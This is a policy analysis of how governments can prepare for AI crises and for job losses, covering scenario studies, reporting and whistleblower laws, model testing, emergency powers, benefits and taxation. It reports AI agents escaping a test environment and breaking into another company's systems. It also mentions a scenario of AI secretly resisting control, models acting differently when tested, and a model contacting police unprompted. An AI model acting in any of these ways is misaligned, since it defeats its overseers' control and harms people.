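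They began by collecting scenarios of loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers. For loss of control, the questions were whether a few actors or many had the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had already begun to improve itself. When several scenarios fitted, they took the more severe. They chose scenarios this way to avoid the bias of an earlier American exercise, in which 12 of 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism and the resulting list of capabilities leaned towards terrorism too.

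The team then assessed each capability in each scenario with three yes-or-no tests, which they call gates:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?

They also scored its effectiveness and its side effects from one to three. They did not combine these ratings into a total, so a government can apply its preferred decision rule to the same set, including any of the five the study offers.

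| Decision rule | What the government buys |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Capabilities that help in many scenarios without severe side effects |
| Strict effectiveness | Only those that would change the outcome of the crisis |
| Misuse-averse | Only those that cost the state money and effort but endanger nobody else |
| Minimax | Those that have no substitute, so that no single gap ruins the response |
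| Tail insurance | Those needed for protection against the very worst cases |

The minimax rule here does not involve regret. The no-regret label is also weaker than it sounds, because every scenario in the set is a crisis. A capability that scores well under this rule would help in many crises, but a government can't use the score to judge whether the capability would be worth its cost if no crisis came.

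Coordination, which covers mobilising a government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government could start on it before deciding how much risk to accept. Under the strict effectiveness rule, however, mobilising institutions met the standard in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use met it in 32%, the highest share. Coordination does well on any rule that counts the crises in which it helps, because almost every emergency needs somebody in charge, but it would seldom be enough to stop a crisis.

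Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding, and some needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once. If that is right, a government that buys only six of the 12 may get nothing for its money. Officials would also need to calculate one break-even probability for the whole set, because if they calculated one for each capability, the first 11 would look worthless and the last would seem to avert the whole loss. Biological scenarios had far fewer indispensable capabilities, and existing institutions could improvise more of the response. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks.

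These results demonstrate the method more than they guide spending. The team listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, and each of those received at most two ratings, all from team members. No outside panel of experts checked whether a capability was indispensable, and even experts would be making informed guesses about events that have never happened. The finding about loss of control is especially sensitive to these judgments, since changing a few answers on necessity would shrink the set of twelve. The ratings also rank capabilities by priority without estimating their costs. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately specify no triggers, so a government that adopted their list would still have to decide when to pay for the more expensive items.

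### How the UK uses scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) gives British officials a common set of five scenarios to test policies against. They are built from six uncertainties: AI capability, who has access to it, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows. It continues in "Augmented Growth", where workers adapt well, and in "Transformation Economy", where large numbers lose their jobs. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task and some systems secretly resist human control.

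The office gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It also leaves out any response by the UK government, so that officials can add their own policy and see what changes. For example, a team designing a retraining scheme could test it in Slow Burn, where job losses stay within certain sectors and junior roles, and then in Transformation Economy, where far more people need retraining and most of the profits from AI go overseas, perhaps leaving less tax revenue to fund it. If the scheme works only in Slow Burn, the team needs a way to expand or replace it.

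Mengesha and colleagues want to identify what a government must be able to do, which scenarios of this kind leave out. They compared their crises with the office's five futures and found that each crisis could happen in at least two of the futures, though few fit Slow Burn.

The scenarios are also becoming outdated quickly. In both slow scenarios, AI still has trouble producing novel insights in 2030. But by October 2026, four months after the scenarios were published, AI was already producing such insights in mathematics. Slow adoption and modest job losses remain quite possible, but officials should now treat the slow scenarios' account of AI's abilities as less plausible than the others.

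### Do unweighted futures hide a forecast?

Critics can object that planners who refuse to assign probabilities still do so implicitly. If a capability scores well because it helps in 20 of 28 scenarios, the score gives every scenario equal weight. Adding five more cyberattack scenarios to the list would make cyber defences look better, even though the world would be no more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues concede that without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios acts as the weighting. Using fixed questions to choose scenarios makes this bias easier to see, but another team could choose different questions.

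The objection is correct about any method that counts or averages scenarios, but the hidden weights don't always affect the decision. Analysts can change them and see whether the preferred policy changes. In the regret table, launching now beats preparing and waiting only if a disaster without warning is more than about 10% likely. The example's figures put it at 0.4%, so an adviser could think it twenty times as likely and still reject the launch. Advisers would need to argue about the odds only if some of them thought the figure was close to 10%.

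The same test divides the pilot's hedges into two groups. Coordination helps in so many kinds of crisis that it would probably still rank high under most changes to the weights, and naming a lead agency for each kind costs little. The value of powers to contain computing equipment, models and infrastructure depends heavily on how likely the existential scenarios are, because the capabilities that only those scenarios called for in the pilot were all forms of containment. A government can put off the argument about those odds while it improves coordination, but not when it considers containment powers.

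## Hedges that let a government see and respond

Officials can coordinate well in a crisis only if they know what is happening, understand it, and have the legal power to respond. Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) designed their strategy of radical optionality to build these abilities in advance. Their argument, in LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), starts from four assumptions:

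- AI could bring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what abilities, risks and benefits such systems would have.
- A technology this powerful, with military uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

The last assumption is the reason to start early. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure channels for company secrets, and pass laws flexible enough to stay useful. Winter and Bullock argue that if it waits until the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. An unprepared government might regulate harshly or incompetently, so they think companies that dislike regulation should favour preparation too. They accept that most of the effort would be redundant if AI progress stalled.

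Winter and Bullock also argue that even a 5% chance of helping would justify almost unlimited spending. They don't need such a strong claim, because most of the measures they list cost millions of dollars, not hundreds of billions.

### Reporting, transparency and whistleblowers

A transparency law makes companies publish information about their models, and a reporting law makes them give it to a government agency. Winter and Bullock want both because outside researchers can check what companies publish, but trade secrets and dangerous details are safer in a confidential report.

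The burden on companies can be small. Under President Biden, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and how they protect their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months, though this doesn't count the work needed to prepare it. The companies didn't object to the basic idea, but some conservatives objected to its legal basis, the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industry and national defence. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

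California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks, which many of them were already doing voluntarily. Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, companies also write a report on each model explaining how it complies with their safety framework, and send some of these documents to the European AI Office. According to The Future Society, a policy organisation, California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, but no US federal plan covers what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

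Winter and Bullock next propose independent audits, in which outsiders check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Audits burden companies more than reports do, because companies have to open their records to outsiders while protecting their secrets.

Employees may know about dangers that their company doesn't report. Laws that protect whistleblowers cost companies little because they mainly forbid retaliation. But Winter and Bullock say that companies may have to fight frivolous lawsuits from former staff, and that employees may find it easier to leave with trade secrets.

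Existing laws protect people who report crimes better than they protect people who report dangers that break no law. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released a model like it to the public without warning and broken no law. SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job involves assessing or managing those risks. EU whistleblower protection was due to cover reports of AI Act breaches from August 2026, but it generally doesn't cover reports of dangers that breach no EU law.

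A bipartisan US bill introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect whistleblowers who report any "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, found that the bill had not advanced since its introduction. They also describe why employees might stay silent. In 2024, anonymous OpenAI employees complained to the US securities regulator that the company's agreements required them to give up whistleblower rewards and tell the company about any contact with regulators. OpenAI released former employees from these agreements after public criticism.

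### Testing models, and hiring people who can

The US government learns most of what it knows about new models from companies that cooperate voluntarily, and Egan and colleagues warn that this may not last. A developer that looks for problems and publishes them can seem more dangerous than a competitor that stays quiet. Anthropic drew criticism for reporting that its Claude Opus 4 model, in tests that encouraged initiative, often tried to contact the police or journalists about users' misconduct, though later tests found similar behaviour in several rival models. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to help the government test for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers, because the results might expose it to liability. Egan and colleagues want officials to draft a plan for compulsory testing now, in case voluntary cooperation breaks down.

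Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons that companies don't have. Their results also give early warning, because cheaper and openly available models usually match the leading ones soon afterwards. A government that finds a dangerous ability in the best model can start strengthening hospitals' computer systems or its defences against disease before many more people get access to that ability.

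Egan and colleagues compared the money available to the main public testing bodies as of November 2025.

| Body | Funding |
|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $10–20 million in fiscal year 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $88 million for fiscal year 2026, after an initial $134 million |
| European AI Office | About $54 million to begin operations; more than 100 experts |

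Some of the American money came from a fund that agencies usually have to repay within five years. Egan and colleagues propose $59.2 million a year for CAISI. That would pay for 100 staff at $342,000 each, including overheads, $20 million of contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million of computing. The total is about 0.05% of private investment in American AI in 2024.

The invented example of a $1,000 billion disaster shows roughly what better testing could be worth. Its signpost gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases where no disaster is coming, and a prepared government then wastes $50 billion. Ten years of CAISI at the proposed budget would cost $592 million. CAISI would pay for itself if it cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to just under 9%, provided the signpost still caught as many real disasters. That is a small improvement, though tests might not improve the signpost at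 all if models behave differently when they recognise a test.

Hiring may be harder than finding the money. The best-paid AI evaluation job in the 2025 budget request of CAISI's parent agency paid $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its evaluation team. Winter and Bullock suggest faster hiring, higher pay, and a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency. They also want the EU to resist political pressure to balance jobs among member states' nationals. A reserve corps would presumably be cheap in quiet years, but many of its members would work for the companies whose models had caused the emergency, so the government would still need its own experts.

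In June 2026 a US House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described CAISI as a "tiny" body with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. Its staff were reporting to the White House, an arrangement that raised concerns about its independence. Unpublished results can still inform officials, but outsiders can't tell whether those officials have ignored a warning.

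### Model security and flexible definitions

A government can't delay the release of a dangerous model if a foreign state has already stolen it. Winter and Bullock want the US government to write detailed voluntary standards for physical security and cybersecurity at AI companies and their suppliers, and to share what it knows about foreign spies. The government could make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts, as the Defense Department already does for cybersecurity. Taxpayers would pay for the standards, and companies would pay for the locks, guards and software. The burden on companies could be significant, although Winter and Bullock don't think so. Protection against a determined foreign intelligence service could be expensive, and a company that relies on federal contracts would have little choice but to comply.

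Laws also need to define the models they cover, and a fixed definition can quickly go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new law to change the threshold, but an agency could have updated it much faster.

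Letting an agency change the definition, however, leaves companies less certain of the rules and takes control away from legislators. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably put the $100 million figure into SB 1047 to assure start-ups that the bill would not apply to them. Winter and Bullock would limit how much an agency may decide and have elected politicians supervise it. The EU allows its AI Office to revise much of the definition of a high-risk general-purpose model. But the AI Act itself applies the rules to models, not companies, so developers often can't tell whether a modified model counts as a new one.

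### Planning for the first hours of a crisis

Before a government can respond to an emergency, someone has to notice it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found no agreement on which warning signs matter most. Companies' safety frameworks don't say clearly when an incident should be treated as an emergency. Governments rely on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks. Openly published models are even harder to monitor, because anyone can run and modify them in private.

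LawAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious containment failures within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give companies a clearer duty to warn the government. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case" stating its claims about the model's safety. Any later event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. Officials would then contain the harm if necessary, investigate, and strengthen defences. Vague claims would make the duty easy to avoid, so officials would have to check the case before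 release.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) recommends borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, whose analysts agree in advance which developments would point to an attack and then watch for them.

Once a government detects an AI emergency, someone has to lead the response. Egan and colleagues recommend a standing group led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council, with CAISI as technical adviser. Their model is the Cyber Response Group, which has brought US security agencies together since 2016. That group meets both during and between crises, and can set up an operational team, as it did after the SolarWinds hack in 2020. The new group would write playbooks listing the powers available in each kind of emergency and the people who must be told. Such plans need regular revision, and the US plan for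 major cyberattacks went eight years without a substantive update.

In February 2025, China released a national emergency plan that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

The US government already has many emergency powers, but Egan and colleagues show that each has limits.

| Power | What it allows | Main limit |
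|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | The president can activate more than 130 powers in other laws | Creates no new powers itself |
| Defense Production Act | The president can direct industry and demand information for national defence | Its main powers lapsed in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed them by 1 November |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president can block or regulate international transactions | The threat must come largely from abroad |
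| Cybersecurity agency directives | The agency can order urgent fixes within hours or days | Bind only civilian federal agencies and firms running systems for the government |
| "Good cause" exception | Agencies can issue rules without waiting for public comment | Critics say agencies overuse it |

None of these clearly fits an AI system that escapes from an American company's data centre. The threat would be domestic, the computers would be privately owned, and any link to defence production might be weak.

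Britain has a similar gap. In a September 2025 report, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, warned that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that officials who need action within hours might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything". *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, by Nathan Gevao of the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the report's recommendations. They would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models during a crisis, and would require companies to report serious incidents.

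The think tank's plan costs developers little because it leaves models largely unregulated. Shaffer Shane accepts that more dangerous models would then be in wider use than he would like, so the plan depends heavily on the response working. Britain also has limited authority over companies based abroad. It could block British users' access to a model, but that would not stop the model running in another country.

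British MPs have since proposed amending a cybersecurity bill so that the government could close data centres if an AI system threatened a catastrophe, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security.

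A government that acts late may be unable to contain an AI system, whatever the law allows. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three last resorts: a specialised AI that would hunt down the rogue system, a shutdown of the global internet, and a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics. Any of them might fail, and all could do severe collateral damage. The power to disconnect one data centre is therefore much more useful in the first hour than a week later.

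Exercises can show a government, before a real emergency, that it lacks a power it needs or that someone it must reach doesn't answer the phone. The US cybersecurity agency ran two on AI in 2024. Officials, staff from Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, and foreign observers took part in the first, and the agency used the lessons from both in a guide to sharing information about AI incidents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise on a harder case, in which players acted as the senior committee of the National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

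Governments can also learn from real incidents if someone investigates them. Egan and colleagues propose a full-time review board with the power to demand evidence. An earlier board for cyberattacks had part-time members and could not demand evidence. It completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

### What a panel of experts expected

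RAND asked 24 US experts in AI technology and policy how well 11 kinds of legal and policy measure would work. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds and can revise them after seeing what the others think. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports that the experts were unsure whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and that they grew more doubtful about feasibility over the rounds.

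The experts thought most highly of voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They were least hopeful about mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. This supports the cheaper half of Winter and Bullock's list, but not the audits they want as a next step. The experts also thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest focusing on measures that don't need the federal government, including legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in AI models.

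The study is less useful for crisis planning, because it was about how to make developers reduce the chance of a catastrophe. It is also a small survey from January and February 2025, well before the containment failures of 2026. Those failures may have changed what experts think is possible, but if the panel was right about Congress, they can't have made federal legislation much easier.

### Too soon, or never

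Libertarian critics fear that a government with new tools will use them too early. Winter and Bullock admit they can't rule this out, but reply that their measures mainly provide information and staff, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They deliberately left out wider emergency powers, which governments can abuse.

The invented example shows how serious the objection could be. In it, preparation costs $1 billion and has a net value of $1.3 billion, provided the government waits for the signpost before launching the $50 billion programme. Launching without waiting is about $42 billion worse on average. Preparation would therefore not be worth buying if it created even a 3% chance of launching without waiting. This is a strong argument against giving ministers an unconditional power to close data centres, but a much weaker one against testing and reporting, which make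 a mistaken launch less likely.

Supporters of strict regulation have the opposite worry, that "prepare now, regulate later" suits the industry because the regulation never follows. Companies have little reason to fight measures that require only one email from them every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested a larger role for CAISI, and either could cite an expanded CAISI as proof that stricter rules are unnecessary. In September 2026 some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

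Congress could also remove some of the existing protection. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal to write existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years. Winter and Bullock oppose overriding state laws before federal ones are ready to replace them. They point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a ban on state regulation would probably last, with no federal law to fill the gap. The same low output also weakens their own strategy, because a Congress that passes so few laws may not regulate later either.

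Winter and Bullock reply that drastic measures such as an international ban have no realistic chance at present, so people who want them lose nothing by supporting cheap preparation in the meantime. Congress can also move fast after a shock, as it did in March 2020, when it negotiated and passed its main Covid-19 relief law in little more than a week. But a safety rule passed after an AI disaster comes too late to prevent it, whereas relief money can still help after a pandemic has begun.

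A better answer, which Winter and Bullock mention only briefly, is to pass strict rules now that take effect only if a stated condition occurs. Congress would not need to vote again, but companies would have far more reason to fight such a law than to fight a duty to send an email.

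## Hedges against sudden loss of work and wages

Laws that take effect only when a stated condition is met are rare in AI regulation, but Congress passed one for unemployment benefits in 1970. When unemployment in a state rises far enough, the Extended Benefits programme gives extra weeks of payments to people who have used up their ordinary benefits. These payments can start late, and Congress has repeatedly added emergency extensions. Still, a government worried about mass layoffs from AI can start by improving an existing programme, while it would have to build most of what it needs to handle a rogue AI system.

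AI could deprive people of their wages temporarily or for good. In a temporary shock, companies lay off many workers within a few years, but new kinds of work appear and most people eventually find new jobs. In a lasting fall in demand for labour, employers need far fewer people, or will hire them only at much lower pay, however hard the unemployed look for work. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, the former White House adviser Gene Sperling calls this one of the most important and uncertain debates about AI. Many of the people he cites, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, expect AI to add jobs overall, as earlier technologies did.

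An accountant who loses an $80,000-a-year job in a temporary shock needs enough money to keep her home while she searches or retrains. The government can borrow to pay for this because tax revenue will recover when she and others go back to work. But if demand for accountants and most other office workers is gone for good, a year of benefits only postpones her loss. She then needs an income that doesn't depend on a job, and the government has to fund it by taxing something other than wages. Both cases begin with the same layoffs, so officials probably won't know at first which one they face.

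### Benefits that arrive on time

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) treats reliable payment systems as a foundation for everything else. Many US states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems, which could not keep up with the number of claims during the pandemic. States took months to put emergency extensions into effect and paid out billions of dollars improperly. Modern systems could process claims faster, adjust payments when legislators change the rules, and check identities across state lines.

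Better systems would also reduce fraud and delay in an ordinary recession, so they are close to a no-regret measure. They have to come first because most other kinds of support depend on them, and replacing software state by state takes years. Many other countries are further behind. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52% of the world's population has any social protection.

Faster computers won't help people who don't qualify for unemployment benefits. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, published by the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, reports that benefit claims in 2026 have not risen with unemployment, and that researchers attribute this to differences between state rules. A graduate who can't find a first job usually has no earnings record and so gets no benefits. This gap is serious because early US evidence points to weaker job growth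 for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

The federal government may soon make unemployment benefits harder to claim. In November, the U.S. Department of Labor proposed a rule, *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026), that would require claimants to complete at least five job-search activities a week or meet an equivalent standard. This may be reasonable when employers have vacancies, but after mass layoffs it would make people spend time documenting searches for jobs that don't exist.

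### Extensions that switch themselves on

A bill that Senate Democrats introduced in July 2025 would replace the old triggers with a simple series of steps based on a three-month average of the unemployment rate. The Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) lists the steps.

| Unemployment rate | Extra weeks of benefits |
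|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 |
| 6.5% | 26 |
| 7.5% | 39 |
| 8.5% | 52 |

The first step would also apply if the national average rose half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year. A rise from 4% to 4.5% would be enough, which would help if layoffs came suddenly when unemployment was low. The federal government would pay the full cost of the extra weeks instead of half, so states would have less reason to resist them.

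The bill would also create a Jobseeker Allowance of $250 a week, normally for 26 weeks, for self-employed people, new entrants to the workforce and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover. If unemployment rose above 7.5%, people with a documented history of self-employment could claim more, up to about 75% of their previous earnings.

An extension of unemployment benefits costs almost nothing while it is dormant. Once triggered, it would cost about $10 billion for every million people who draw, say, $400 a week for 26 extra weeks. Some economists worry that longer benefits discourage people from looking for work. Anthropic cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic that found little of this effect and showed that the payments helped families keep up essential spending. Employment recovered after both downturns, so the research is better evidence for extensions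 in a temporary shock than in a lasting one.

An ordinary recession unrelated to AI would also trigger the ladder. Such a false alarm wastes little income support, because the recipients really have lost their jobs. In the invented example of a $1,000 billion disaster, false alarms account for $4.9 billion of the $5.7 billion that a prepared government spends on average. If each dollar of income support paid out in a false alarm did 50 cents' worth of good, the net gain from preparing would rise from $1.3 billion to about $3.75 billion. Governments can therefore set lower thresholds for benefits than for measures that restrict AI.

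### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and accept a lower-paid one. If a policy covers half the loss, a worker whose pay falls from $60,000 to $44,000 receives $8,000 a year for a limited time. Payments start when the worker takes the new job, which is when unemployment benefits stop, so wage insurance gives people a reason to return to work sooner.

From 2009, the United States offered wage insurance to workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, covering up to $10,000 of the gap between their old and new wages. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit, who should otherwise be much alike. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports their finding that eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8% to 17% during the first two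 years, then the effect faded to zero. Eligibility also raised total earnings by $18,000 over four years. The programme more than paid for itself through higher revenue, even before counting savings on other benefits such as disability insurance.

Anthropic calls the evidence from Canada and Germany less encouraging, citing a 2001 study of a Canadian earnings supplement (Bloom et al.) and a 2006 German evaluation (Brussig et al.). The American result also comes from people close to 50 who had lost their jobs to trade, and may not apply to a 25-year-old programmer. A government should probably try wage insurance on a wider group before assuming that it pays for itself. If the savings did not appear, covering a million people at up to $10,000 each could cost $10 billion.

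Wage insurance doesn't need a fund that grows over decades, so legislators could set it up fairly quickly. But it works only if there are jobs to take, and it does nothing for people who stay in the same job while AI pushes down their pay.

### Paying people because AI took their jobs

Displacement insurance would give extra help to workers who lost their jobs to AI, perhaps with money from companies that gained from AI. It appeals to a sense of fairness and costs less than helping everyone. But someone has to decide whether AI caused each layoff. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, questions whether anyone can do this reliably. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or hide its role if admitting it would cost them money.

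The United States has tried something similar for trade. Under a 1962 law, Trade Adjustment Assistance offered workers up to 75% of their old wage for a year if they could show that imports were the major cause of their layoff. Those in training could receive it for another 26 weeks. President Kennedy had promised this help while seeking support for lower tariffs. For more than six years after the programme began, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received. Equitable Growth blames the strict law, the tariff commission's even stricter reading of it, and neglect by the White House.

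Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then cut the payments and judged claims more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981. Later presidents expanded the programme again, most of all in 2009, but Congress let it lapse in 2022.

The programme also reached few of the people it was meant for. Competition from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. At 130,000 workers a year, such a programme would take 77 years to cover the 10 million job losses that the experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues attributed to rapid AI progress.

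Researchers disagree about how much the program helped the people it did reach. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, largely because people earned less while they trained. But the evaluation followed them for only four years, which included the Great Recession. In 2018 Hyman used 20 years of census data to compare workers whose petitions went to lenient government investigators with workers whose petitions went to strict ones. Workers with lenient investigators were more likely to get help, for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. He found that retraining raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, after an initial loss of about $10,000. Hyman's result deserves more weight because he followed people for longer and dealt better with differences between those who got help and those who didn't.

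The main failure, then, was in reaching people. Equitable Growth recommends erring on the side of including too many workers, setting a maximum number of days for a decision, and presuming that people in high-risk occupations qualify. It would help people displaced by AI mainly through universal programs, supplemented by targeted support. That seems right, because a warehouse worker who loses her job for reasons unrelated to AI needs the money at least as much as a better-paid analyst replaced by AI.

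Governments can also lose votes when they break promises of help. Yotam Margalit found that job losses from foreign competition turned more voters against the party in office than other job losses did, and that the effect was larger where officials had rejected more applications for help.

### Giving people capital in advance

Capital accounts are investment accounts that the government opens for individuals. The US government already puts money into accounts for newborn children. Anthropic proposes extending them to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to every working-age adult. People could draw on them to retrain or move house.

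These accounts must start long before anyone needs them. At a 7% annual return, $1,000 grows to about $7,600 in thirty years but only $1,310 in four. The smaller sum is little more than five weeks of the proposed Jobseeker Allowance. Giving $1,000 to each of roughly 200 million working-age Americans would cost $200 billion. Anthropic accepts that the accounts could not by themselves make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

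Anthropic suggests putting shares in AI companies into the accounts. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of those companies, the shares should gain value as wages fall. But fierce competition between AI companies could pass most of the gains to their customers, and the shares might then do badly even while jobs disappear.

A public wealth fund holds such investments collectively and can pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska's oil-financed fund has done since 1982. Unlike private accounts, it can also direct more money to the people who lose most. The difficulty is size, since a fund would need $6.5 trillion to pay each of about 260 million American adults $1,000 a year from a 4% return. A government could build one faster by taking shares instead of cash. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for taxes that AI companies would pay in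 equity. Whoever controls the fund would then have a say in how those companies operate.

### Taxes that don't rest on wages

Most of these measures need money at a time when the government may be collecting less of it. Rich countries raise most of their revenue from taxes on labour income, and Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that this revenue may shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest. *Position* (2026), which makes a case for research on taxing AI use, gives their formula for the most that a government could collect from labour:

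largest labour-tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes on it rise. With ε at 0.5, the limit is 46% of GDP if capital receives 40% of income, but only 18% if capital receives 80%. No sensible government would tax up to the limit, but the comparison shows that higher rates on wages can't make up for the loss.

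Korinek and Lockwood see consumption taxes as a possible main source of revenue while people still do most of the spending. People who live on dividends pay these taxes too. Later, AI systems would use a growing share of resources themselves, and taxes on human consumption might no longer raise enough. The government would then have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, because taking too much early leaves less to tax later.

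In *The future of tax policy*, a companion article for the Brookings Institution, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that some reforms make sense now, while others would do harm if adopted before AI systems are far more autonomous. Brookings discloses that Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and says the company had no input into the analysis.

Other economists have studied when a tax on AI itself becomes worthwhile. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) presents a model in which this happens when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones. Critics say such taxes are hard to define, administer and justify. Ordinary software such as spreadsheets also replaces clerks, and taxing AI that helps workers could slow the growth that would pay for their support.

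A bill from August 2026 would impose such a tax immediately. According to the Office of Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), large AI companies would pay according to their revenue from AI products or the value of the tokens they sell, whichever is higher. Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process. The tax would fund public jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care. Its rate would rise with unemployment, providing more money when more people need work. But a recession caused by, say, an oil shock would also raise the rate, so AI companies would pay more tax even though AI hadn't caused the job losses.

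New taxes can take a very long time to introduce. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that governments adopted taxes such as the modern income tax and value added tax in response to major economic shifts, sometimes belatedly. The United States still has no general federal consumption tax. It could shorten the delay by passing one at a very low rate, so that companies and tax collectors have the necessary systems before the government needs the revenue.

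### What the AI companies propose

Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, sorts these measures into three tiers by the unemployment rate.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with workers changing jobs rapidly | Capital accounts, wage insurance, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for companies that redeploy staff, training linked to employers, better job matching |
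| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for hard-hit industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out and to new entrants who can't find work |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Automatic benefit extensions with a common minimum payment, larger wage insurance, new taxes and ways to share income from capital, more public spending on care and community work |

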